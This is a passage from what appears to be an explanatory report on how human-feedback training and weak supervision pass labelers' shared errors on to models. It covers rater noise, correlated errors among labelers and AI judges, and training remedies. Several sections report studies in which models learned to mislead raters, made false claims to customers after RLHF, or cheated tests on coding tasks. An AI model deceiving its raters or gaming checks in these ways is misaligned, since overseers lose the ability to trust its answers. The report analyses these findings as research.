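The 91% doesn't measure label errors, because the swap came after the choice and a real labeling platform would have recorded the original click. The experiment shows that many raters have weak preferences, which could make their labels random, patterned or both.

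The workers' choices seem partly random. They matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Two raters who each independently picked the better reply about two thirds of the time would agree about 56% of the time. Random errors like these tend to cancel when a reward model learns from many comparisons.

Wu tested how much random error a reward model tolerates by reversing some of the labels in HH-RLHF and training two small reward models on the altered data. With 10% of labels reversed at random, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% reversed, by 4.5. But the average difference between its scores for preferred and rejected replies halved when only about 16% of labels were reversed. Reversing the 30% of labels where the preference was weakest, which is also where a rater is most easily swayed,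 did far more damage than reversing the 30% where it was strongest. In the smaller model, it changed the ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23%.

Wu argues that the errors are structured because raters form their preferences while answering, and the task's wording and layout influence those preferences. He cites earlier work in which small changes to wording or layout shifted raters' choices. If all raters see the same layout, it biases their choices in the same direction, which makes the error systematic. The swap experiment does not test this because the experimenter decided which choices to reverse.

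Style also influences the reward model more when raters' preferences about content are weak. In the random-reversal experiment, the correlation between a reply's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed, so the reward model relied more on length as the labels became less informative. Suppose that in the antibiotic example, raters become so unsure of the facts that correctness adds only 0.1 points, while a confident tone still adds 0.4. They pick the correct answer 52.5% of the time when both answers have the same tone, which looks like noise. But when both answers are equally correct, they pick the confident one 60% of the time, and the reward model learns to prefer a confident tone.

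## Whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to catch

A rater may approve a wrong answer because it sounds confident, or because the rater overlooks an invented quotation or a bug that appears only with unusual inputs. A developer who trains a model on raters' approval rewards the errors they miss, without knowing which errors those are.

### The selection effect

Suppose a model answers 1,000 hard questions and gets 5% of them right. Raters approve all 50 right answers and 5% of the 950 wrong ones, or 47.5. They judge about 95% of the answers correctly, but about 49% of the answers they approve are wrong (47.5 out of 97.5).

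If *p* is the share of answers that are right, *f* is the share of wrong answers that raters approve (the *false-positive rate*), and raters approve every right answer, then

wrong share of approved answers = (1 − p) × f / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With f fixed at 5%, the result depends on how hard the questions are.

| Answers that are right | Approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% |
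| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 83% |

The effect of further training depends on which wrong answers the raters approve. Suppose, for simplicity, that after each round of rating the model learns to give only the approved answers, in the same proportions, and the raters then judge its new answers. If the raters' errors are random slips, each wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing in each round, but if the errors are systematic, the same 5% of the original wrong answers pass every time.

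| Rounds of rating | Wrong answers, if slips are random | Wrong answers, if the same ones always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 49% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 49% |

When raters' errors are random, training favors right answers, because a wrong answer would have to be approved by chance again and again. When the errors are systematic, the wrong answers that raters approve get as much reward as right answers, so training does not remove them. If raters also reject one right answer in ten, these wrong answers get more reward than right ones, and ten more rounds of training raise their share from 49% to about 73%.

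The false-positive rate stays at 5% when raters' slips are random. When the same wrong answers always pass, it rises from 5% to 100% after one round of training, because the model no longer gives any wrong answers that the raters would catch. The model's accuracy increases from 5% to 51% over the same round, so training can make a model more accurate while making its remaining errors harder to catch.

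### An experiment with human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the false-positive rate before and after training. They used two tasks with known correct answers:

- In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice.
- In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, 34 on average.

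Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to questions about written passages, and ten students with Python experience judged programs. The readers could consult the passage and had three minutes per answer. The programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

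Wen and colleagues trained their models on automated rewards instead of the raters' verdicts. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one fitted to earlier human judgments of such arguments and one to general chat preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This deliberately made the reward's errors systematic, because a wrong program that passed both tests always earned full reward.

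| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Rise in approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 |

The model's accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approved, rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming (the paper writes these as percentages). That is a relative increase of about 60% on both tasks. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, raters misjudged 58.5% of answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

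The comparison covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase. Lack of effort does not explain it either, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540).

Raters' comments suggest that before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then for the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on tests instead of reading the code. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the tests a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for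 the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but usually failed the first test a rater wrote.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models with rewards for correct answers only. Accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed reward. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the larger increase.

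### The critique of the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was ordinary RLHF. They retrained the model, planning to build on the experiment, and noticed that it gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The experiment's code turned out to have two problems that the original paper had not mentioned.

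First, the model rarely received enough of the passage to answer the question, because the code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, it judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. Second, the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

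The model's accuracy under the general reward model was about 52% before training and 50% after, about the same as guessing between two options. A model that cannot find the answer can earn more reward only by making its arguments more persuasive.

To test this, Chandna and colleagues reran the general reward setting with three changes. They gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the passages again and kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so part of the original result also depended on the older model or the way it answered.

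They found a milder form of the problem in the programming task. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards dense, hard-to-read solutions. They did not rerun this task, and they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

They also acknowledge that they reran only one of the experiment's three settings, did not repeat the study with human raters, and did not separate the effect of the new model from that of reasoning first. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive for models to mislead, and that deployed systems trained on users' ratings have done so. They doubt whether the experiment shows how strong the effect is in standard training with paid raters.

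The original researchers stand by their claim. They told Chandna and colleagues that they limited the information by design, because a person with little time cannot check a long article either. They added in a written reply that common training software often cuts texts short and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They concede that the line between misleading behavior that a setup induces and misleading behavior that arises unintended is debatable.

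The analogy with a hurried rater is reasonable for the reward model, but it does not justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer. Without the passage, a student has no knowledge it could use to correct its supervisor's errors, so the reading experiment provides little evidence about a student that knows more than its supervisor.

The critique does not undermine the finding that human raters who had the whole passage approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, even though their verdicts were not used in training. The corrected run shows that a model with access to the facts can become much more accurate under the same kind of reward. It does not show whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become harder to catch, because no human rater judged them, and accuracy and the false-positive rate can rise together.

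### A shop assistant that knows the answer

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested models that did have the facts. The title is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech indifferent to the truth. In their main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The customer can see only the prices and asks about a required feature, such as an 8K screen. The chatbot has a table of every product's features, although some entries are unspecified.

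The table below shows how often one chatbot, built on Llama-3-8B, claimed that the cheapest product had the required feature.

| What the chatbot's table contained | Claimed the feature before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A second chatbot, built on Llama-2-7B, changed in much the same way. Liang and colleagues also asked the models directly, with multiple-choice questions, whether each product had the feature. They conclude from the probabilities of the answers that training had mainly weakened the link between what the models represented as true and what they told customers. They warn that these probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

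This is close to the worst case for a student that knows the right answer. The chatbot had the correct answer in its prompt, but after training it gave the false one about two thirds of the time when the product lacked the feature.

But the approval in training came from a language model, not from humans. The models are from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by largely the same group, in which a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose the better of two conversations before learning whether the product met its needs. As training went on, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the actual value of their purchases fell, until on average they would have been better off buying nothing. The experiment shows what happens when a supervisor rewards good news it cannot check. Real customers might be more suspicious, and a paid rater might have the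 table to check claims against.

Liang and colleagues used human participants only later, to check the labels of a language model, o3-mini, which had marked answers as vague, misleading by omission, unsupported or empty. The 1,200 participants judged a sample of answers for the same faults, and their agreement with one another was only slightly better than chance (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The model matched the majority's verdict on 70–90% of items. People seem to find these faults hard to identify consistently, so the labels are less certain than the figures for false claims, which can be checked against the product table.

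### Persuasion is not the same as approval of errors

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute ran four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 people, on how well AI systems change people's minds (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again.

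AI systems shifted opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. After the debaters practiced against the AI, the gap was still 4.1 points. It disappeared only when the researchers slowed the AI to a debater's pace by limiting its messages to about 51 words instead of nearly 300 and adding a delay of about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from supplying more information faster. In a separate study, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising donations for a charity.

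These participants were not doing a rater's job, because policy positions have no answer key and nobody asked the participants to spot mistakes or paid them for accuracy. The study also did not compare models before and after training on approval, so it cannot show that such training made them persuasive. Persuasiveness would also help a model convince a rater of a correct answer.

The study does make one explanation of the reading experiment more plausible. A rater with three minutes to judge a long argument full of claims is in a similar position to these participants, who could not check everything either. If people are persuaded by the number of claims, shorter answers might make errors easier to catch, but the study did not test this. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the judgments of people who audit AI systems only as one of several things that persuasive AI might influence.

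### The argument that mistakes gather where reviewers miss them

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply the selection effect to safety research done by AI systems. The paper, also from the UK AI Security Institute, presents an argument, with no experiments of its own. It is about tasks that lack clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a test of a model's honesty reveals about its behavior after release.

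Training AI systems on human feedback, the argument goes, teaches them to produce research that looks correct to reviewers, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones reviewers overlook. Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, but Bowkis and colleagues think this pressure is stronger for AI-generated research. They add that AI systems may make mistakes no person would make, which reviewers might not think to look for. For instance, an AI system might give a secret test a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

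The argument is sound if reviewers' errors are systematic, as the example with repeated rating shows. But training can raise the share of mistakes that reviewers miss without raising the number they miss. Suppose an untrained system makes 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would miss ten. If training removes 85 of the other 90, 15 mistakes remain and reviewers still miss ten. Each remaining mistake is much more likely to be missed, but the number missed is the same and the research is better.

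The number of undetected mistakes rises only if training creates new ones that reviewers miss, as it did with the simulated customers, or if the system produces more work. Bowkis and colleagues expect the system to produce more work and reviewers to be pressured into checking it quickly. As evidence that models already misbehave on hard tasks, they cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks. But developers caught that behavior, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

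The greatest worry is mistakes that can't be corrected in time. In most fields, later experiments expose the mistakes that reviewers missed. But if reviewers accept a false conclusion that a dangerous model is safe, the evidence against it may appear only after the developer has released the model.

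## Why adding labelers removes independent errors but not shared misconceptions

One reviewer may miss an error that another would catch, so developers often have several people judge each answer and use the majority's verdict. This works well if the reviewers make different mistakes, but adding reviewers does not help if they all overlook the same error, such as an invented quotation.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

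In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's error doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, its accuracy falls toward 0% instead.

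Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a limit on the error for n voters when p is above one half:

chance that the majority is wrong ≤ e^(−2n(p − 1/2)²)

With p = 0.8 and 25 voters, the limit is about 1%. A group needs far more voters if each is barely better than chance. With p = 0.55, it takes about 1,400 voters to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

Labelers' errors can violate the independence condition even if the labelers never meet. Two people who read the same health advice as children may both believe that antibiotics cure influenza, so if one answers wrongly, the other is more likely to as well.

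### Ten questions that most labelers get wrong

Suppose a developer has 100 yes-or-no questions. On 90 of them, each labeler is right 80% of the time. The other ten touch on a popular false belief, and each labeler is right only 20% of the time. Labelers answer each question independently of one another. The last column shows the jury theorem's prediction if each labeler's overall accuracy, 74%, applied to every question.

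| Labelers per question | Majority right on the 90 | Majority right on the 10 | Majority right on all 100 | Prediction from 74% everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 82% | 83% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 85% | 89% |
| 11 | 99% | 1% | 89% | 96% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 90% | 99.5% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 90% | 100% |

With three labelers, the prediction is nearly correct, so the developer would get little warning from a small trial. With 25, the developer expects one error in 200 but gets one in ten, because voting removes the errors on the 90 questions and also removes the correct answers on the ten where most labelers share a misconception.

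### The effective number of labelers

We can express the effect of shared errors as a number of labelers. Let ρ be the correlation between two labelers' errors across questions, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

1. Count a labeler as 1 when right and 0 when wrong. This score has variance p(1 − p).
2. The share of n labelers who are right is the average of n such scores. Its variance includes a term p(1 − p) for each labeler and a term ρ × p(1 − p) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, all divided by n². This comes to p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.
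3. For m independent labelers, the variance would be p(1 − p) / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number of labelers = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the number of labelers n grows, the equivalent number of independent labelers approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two labelers' errors. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand labelers are worth about ten independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above ten.

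In the example with 100 questions, ρ is the variance of accuracy between questions divided by p(1 − p), or 0.0324 / 0.1924 ≈ 0.17. Twenty-five labelers are therefore equivalent to about five independent ones, and no number of labelers is equivalent to more than six.

### The floor under a large majority

The effective number measures how steady the vote is. It does not show whether the vote settles on the right answer. Aksu has a separate theorem for that. Let S stand for everything the labelers share on a question, such as its wording and what most of them learned at school, and let p(S) be the chance that a labeler is right in those circumstances. Given S, the labelers err independently. As voters are added, the share who are right settles at p(S), so the majority ends up wrong whenever p(S) is below one half. Provided that p(S) is never exactly one half,

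chance that a very large majority is wrong = chance that p(S) is below one half

In the example, this is 10%. If labelers are instead right 92% of the time on half of the questions and 56% of the time on the other half, one labeler is still right 74% of the time, ρ is still 0.17, and the effective number still stops at six. But p(S) never falls below one half, so the majority's accuracy climbs towards 100%, though slowly, reaching about 86% with 25 labelers and 99.8% with 501. When errors are correlated only because some questions are harder than others, the majority therefore still approaches the perfect accuracy that the jury theorem predicts, but it takes more labelers. A misconception that most labelers hold prevents this, however many labelers are added.

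Whether real labelers have such a floor depends on whether a shared influence sometimes misleads nearly all of them. In a common statistical model, a labeler errs when the sum of a shared influence and a private one, both normally distributed, passes a threshold. The shared influence is occasionally strong enough to mislead nearly everyone, so the floor is always above zero. For labelers who are right 80% of the time, the floor is 0.4% if the shared influence supplies a tenth of the sum's variance, 3% if it supplies a fifth, and 9% if it supplies two fifths.

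### What the student learns from a majority

If the ten difficult questions stand for a tenth of all topics, the simple student described earlier reaches 90% accuracy when trained on a great many questions with one label each. It answers with the most common label on each topic, which amounts to a majority vote within the topic. The labels it trains on are 74% accurate, so its PGR is (90 − 74) / (100 − 74), or about 0.62. If the developer instead pays for very many labels per question, the combined labels are 90% accurate, the student again reaches 90%, and its PGR is 0.

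Extra labelers remove independent errors before training, but the student would have averaged out those errors during training anyway. The extra labelers are still worth paying for when questions are scarce, because the student then needs fewer examples per topic. But the errors left in the labels are all ones the student can learn, which is the worst case for the student.

Adding labelers also removes the evidence against the false belief. With one labeler per question, one label in five on the affected topics is correct and contradicts the rest. With the majority vote of three labelers, one in ten is correct, and with 25 labelers almost none are. This matters most for a student with prior knowledge. The ideal reasoner from the earlier illustration starts out ten trillion to one in favor of the view that the labels are correct answers with random slips. With one labeler per question, it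 would need about 410 labeled questions to become undecided between that view and an accurate account of what the labelers believe. It would need about 210 with the majority vote of three labelers and about 90 with the vote of a very large group.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by training the student on every labeler's vote. The training data then includes the dissenting votes, but a student that gives the most common answer will still repeat the shared misconception.

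### How much human crowds share

In CIFAR-10N, taking the majority of three workers' labels halved the error rate, but the workers' errors were not independent. All three were right on about 60% of images, and their majority was wrong on 9.0%. If they had erred independently at the measured rates of 17–18%, those figures would have been about 56% and at most 8.3%. The difference implies a correlation between 0.09 and 0.16, which makes the three workers equivalent to about 2.3 to 2.5 independent ones. A much larger group with the same correlation would be equivalent to between six and eleven.

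Some of the errors that remained after majority voting were clearly systematic. Wei and colleagues found that the majority labels still contained too many automobiles and ships and too few deer and cats. Voting also closed only about a third of the accuracy gap between the network trained on single workers' labels and the one trained on correct labels.

Averaging a crowd's estimates of a quantity has the same limit. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people at a public event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The average of all the answers had 52% less error than a typical individual's answer. Averaging thousands of answers would have removed nearly all the error if people's errors had been unbiased and independent, so the error that remained was shared across the crowd.

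### Panels of language models

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and combine several into a panel hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on the sentence-inference task described earlier. The 1,000 main items came from a dataset in which 100 people labeled each item, and their majority label served as the correct answer.

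The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone and about 94% for a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

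Different prompts hardly changed the effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Choosing models from different companies did not help much either. Two models from the same family had only slightly more similar errors than two from different families, and the three most similar pairs all paired models from different companies. On other datasets, the effective number was between 2.0 and 2.5.

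Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth about 4.0 to 5.8 on these tasks, roughly twice as much as the models. This comparison favors people because of how the estimate was made. It drew ten labels at random from the 100 collected for each item and counted an answer as an error only if it differed from what most of the 100 had said, so it leaves out any misconception that most people share. Some of the models' shared errors may also reflect a shared reading of the instructions. On the items that all nine models got wrong, about half of their verdicts wrongly claimed a contradiction.

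Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured panels that choose the better of two answers, a task closer to the ratings used in RLHF. Their main panel had ten judges, made by prompting each of five small open models in two styles. The average correlation was 0.21 and the effective number of judges was 3.51. That looks better than the result for Kohli's nine judges, but these ten were right only about 63% of the time, and weaker judges make more errors that look random, which lowers the correlation.

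Three of the strongest models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 92% of the time on average, with a correlation of 0.56. Together they were worth 1.41 judges. Adding weaker judges to a panel can raise the effective number without improving the verdicts:

| Panel | Effective number | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong models from different companies | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six strong models and five small open ones | 3.83 | 91.5% |

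Hossain and colleagues therefore warn that the effective number does not predict a majority's accuracy. They also found that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable. The number is more useful as a check on overconfidence. In up to 28% of their samples of 100 comparisons, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference between two systems, but a test that counted each comparison once did not.

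Averaging repeated answers from one model barely reduces error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 estimation questions. They split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question and a remainder specific to that answer. Averaging shrinks only the remainder, and the model's average error made up about 91% of the variance. Thirty answers from one model were therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, and averaging them reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%. Thirty answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent answers.

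### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

A developer can use disagreements between labelers to find out who is unreliable and which questions need checking, but not to detect a mistake they all make. Suppose three raters give an essay 7, 8 and 9 points. If the essay deserves 8, their errors are −1, 0 and +1. If it deserves 5, their errors are +2, +3 and +4. The raters' marks, and therefore their disagreements, are the same in both cases.

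Li and Cai state a general result that comparing supervisors reveals only how far each one's error is from the average error. If each supervisor's answer is the truth plus an error, then adding any quantity h to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the answers unchanged. Having the same supervisors answer any number of new questions does not change this.

The missing part can change which blend of supervisors a student learns best from. The pair of situations from Li and Cai described earlier, which differ only in the truth, also includes a second supervisor. Under one truth, the student learns best with weights of 5/8 on supervisor A and 3/8 on supervisor B, and under the other, the best weights are reversed. These results are about linear students, whereas the step with h doesn't involve a student.

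Yes-or-no votes have the same problem. In the example with 100 questions, about 80% of a large group chooses the same answer on each question. The majority is right on 90 questions and wrong on ten, but the vote counts look the same. A developer who sends only close votes to an expert would send none of the ten. If 95% of labelers held the false belief, those ten questions would look like the most reliable in the set, and a filter that kept only high-agreement labels would favor them.

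### Estimating who is reliable

The standard way to improve on a simple majority vote is a method Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It estimates the correct answers and each labeler's error rates together. It starts with the majority answers and compares each labeler's answers with them to estimate how often that person mistakes one answer for another. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to reliable labelers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The method assumes that labelers' errors are independent given the correct answer.

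Weighting labelers by how often they agree with the majority works well when the unreliable labelers are a minority or err in different ways. A careless worker who clicks at random soon loses influence. But the method can fail when most labelers share a misconception. Suppose three laypeople and two doctors label 1,000 medical questions, 100 of which depend on whether antibiotics cure viral illnesses. The laypeople believe they do, and no one makes any other errors. The majority answer is then false on those 100 questions, so the laypeople agree with the majority on all 1,000 questions and the doctors on only 900. The next round gives the doctors less weight, which makes the false answers harder to overturn, and the method ends up rating the doctors as the least accurate labelers.

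Kohli tried the method on the nine judges. On the main dataset it was right on 70.7% of items, slightly worse than the simple majority's 72.0%. On one other dataset it gained 0.8 points. Weighting judges by their true accuracy, which requires the answer key, reached only 72.2%.

Repeated checking fails in a similar way. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, each approval multiplies the odds that a label is correct by 4.5, and five approvals turn even odds into a probability above 99.9%. But if reviewers share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, they may also approve the wrong label 90% of the time, and then five approvals are no evidence that the label is correct. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a system which treats such approvals as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a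 wrong label. Their alternative considers both the possibility that the label is correct and the possibility that the reviewers share a bias. It can stop asking for approvals and request a new label or a final ruling from an arbiter. This requires knowing in advance which biases may be present and how strongly they affect each kind of check, which is much of what a developer would want to find out.

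### Asking for more than a vote

Votes leave out some things that labelers know, including what they expect other people to say. In 2017 Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method that uses those expectations. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer, and the method picks the answer that is more common than people predicted, the *surprisingly popular* one. Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they predict that most others will say yes.

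Here are two medical questions with identical votes. (The numbers are invented.)

| Question | Answered yes | Yes-sayers predict | No-sayers predict | Average prediction | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antibiotics cure influenza? | 80% | 95% yes | 85% yes | 93% yes | No |
| Do antibiotics kill bacteria? | 80% | 75% yes | 30% yes | 66% yes | Yes |

The method picks the correct answer both times, although no rule based on the votes alone could. It depends on a minority who know the truth and know that it is unpopular. If nobody knows the truth, the method cannot find it. The method can also fail on an easy question. If everyone predicts that 95% will answer correctly and careless clicking lowers the figure to 80%, the wrong answer is more popular than predicted, so the method picks it.

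Labelers can also give one another reasons. In the experiment by Navajas and colleagues, people made individual estimates, then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on an answer. The average of four group answers was about 49% closer to the truth than the average of 1,400 individual estimates. The group answers were also less biased than the averages of their members' first estimates, so discussion had removed some of the error that averaging leaves in place. Answering a second time did not explain the improvement, because estimates on questions the groups had not discussed improved by less than 3%.

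In a laboratory follow-up, participants mostly said they had shared arguments and reasoned together, though they also gave fairly high ratings to "we followed the individuals who verbally expressed higher confidence". Following confident people is a weakness if they hold the misconception. The questions asked for quantities about which people had vague and differing ideas. If all five members of a group shared the same false belief, no one would object to it.

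Copies of a language model are close to that situation. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had their models debate for three rounds, the spread of answers within a team shrank by 93%, but the error its members shared on each question hardly changed.

Adding a judge who makes different errors helps more than adding another of the same kind. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) had a person and a machine decide separately and asked a second person only when they disagreed. Across six datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, this method was up to ten percentage points more accurate than a vote of three people and used 28–44% fewer human decisions. Some of the gain came from machines that were more accurate than the people. But Berger and colleagues cite evidence that people's decisions correlate more with one another than with machines'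 decisions, and show that this can make a mixed group more accurate than a group of people even when the machine is slightly less accurate than a person. A machine trained on the same people's judgments would lose that advantage because it would learn their misconceptions too.

The most direct remedy is to have an expert, such as a doctor, check a random sample of the majority's labels, including the unanimous ones. Simply adding the doctor's vote to a pool of 25 labelers would change almost nothing. If a tenth of the majority's labels are wrong, checking 30 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one error. Because shared errors follow a pattern, a single example may be enough to reveal a whole topic that the labelers get wrong.

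This works only as far as the expert knows better. Li and Cai consider supposedly correct labels that have an unknown bias, and find that these labels determine only the sum of the truth and the bias. Doctors who all learned the same outdated treatment could check every label and approve the errors.

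## Training methods that reduce the copying of supervisor errors

Adding labelers does not remove an error that most of them share, so researchers also try changing how the student learns from the labels. They stop training early, reward the student for its own answers, leave out doubtful labels, or check some of them. These methods need some sign that distinguishes wrong labels from right ones, which systematic errors may lack.

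### Stopping training early

Early stopping relies on the student learning the task before it learns the supervisor's errors. The developer sets aside some of the supervisor's labels, trains the student on the rest, and regularly checks how well its answers match the labels set aside. The developer then keeps the version that matched them best.

When Burns and colleagues used this rule on the language benchmarks, it raised PGR by about five points, a third of the gain from stopping at the ideal point.

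The medical example shows why the gain is limited. A student that has learned the correct answers matches about 80% of the careless supervisor's unseen labels, and fewer if it goes on to memorize her slips, so the rule picks the version without the slips. A correct student also matches 80% of the misinformed supervisor's unseen labels, but a student that has copied her false belief matches all of them, so the rule picks the version with the false belief.

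Burns and colleagues also tried other ways to keep the student from fitting the labels too closely. They used stronger penalties on large weights, limited how much each layer could change, switched to a loss function designed for noisy labels, and rewarded the student for answering paraphrases of a question consistently. None of these methods clearly improved on plain fine-tuning, though the tests were preliminary. They add that these methods could matter more for students that, unlike theirs, can easily fit the labels.

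### Rewarding the student for its own answers

The *auxiliary confidence loss* assumes that the student is often right when it disagrees with its supervisor. For a yes-or-no question, let w be the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes" and s the probability that the student gives. Let h be the student's own answer as a plain 1 (yes) or 0 (no). The student then minimizes

loss = (1 − α) × CE(s, w) + α × CE(s, h)

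Cross-entropy (CE) is a penalty that is lowest when the student's probability equals the target. The two CE terms together are equivalent to one CE term with the target (1 − α) × w + α × h, a blend of the supervisor's label, w, and the student's own answer, h.

The weight α rises steadily from 0 during the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Burns and colleagues set h to 1 for the half of each batch to which the student gave the highest probabilities, because half of the correct answers in their datasets were "yes". This adjustment is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

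In the following example the correct answer is "no", and the student's own answer is "yes" whenever its probability is above one half.

| | Supervisor wrong, student right | Supervisor right, student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's probability of "yes" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Student's probability of "yes" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Target when α = 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Target when α = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Target when α = 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.775 |

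At α = 0.75, the target is close to the student's own answer, whether or not that answer is right, so a confidence loss helps only where the student is already right. Once α reaches 0.5, the target is never on the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's answer. Labels therefore overturn answers mainly early in training, and if the student picks up one of the supervisor's errors in that period, the confidence term then makes that error harder to correct.

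The gain was large where the student's knowledge was good, as in the rise in median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 mentioned earlier. The students agreed less with their supervisors, mostly because they repeated fewer of their errors. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the labels it trained on. Overfitting also shrank. For large gaps between supervisor and student, using the correct answers instead of the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop training raised PGR by only about 5 points, compared with 15 under plain fine-tuning.

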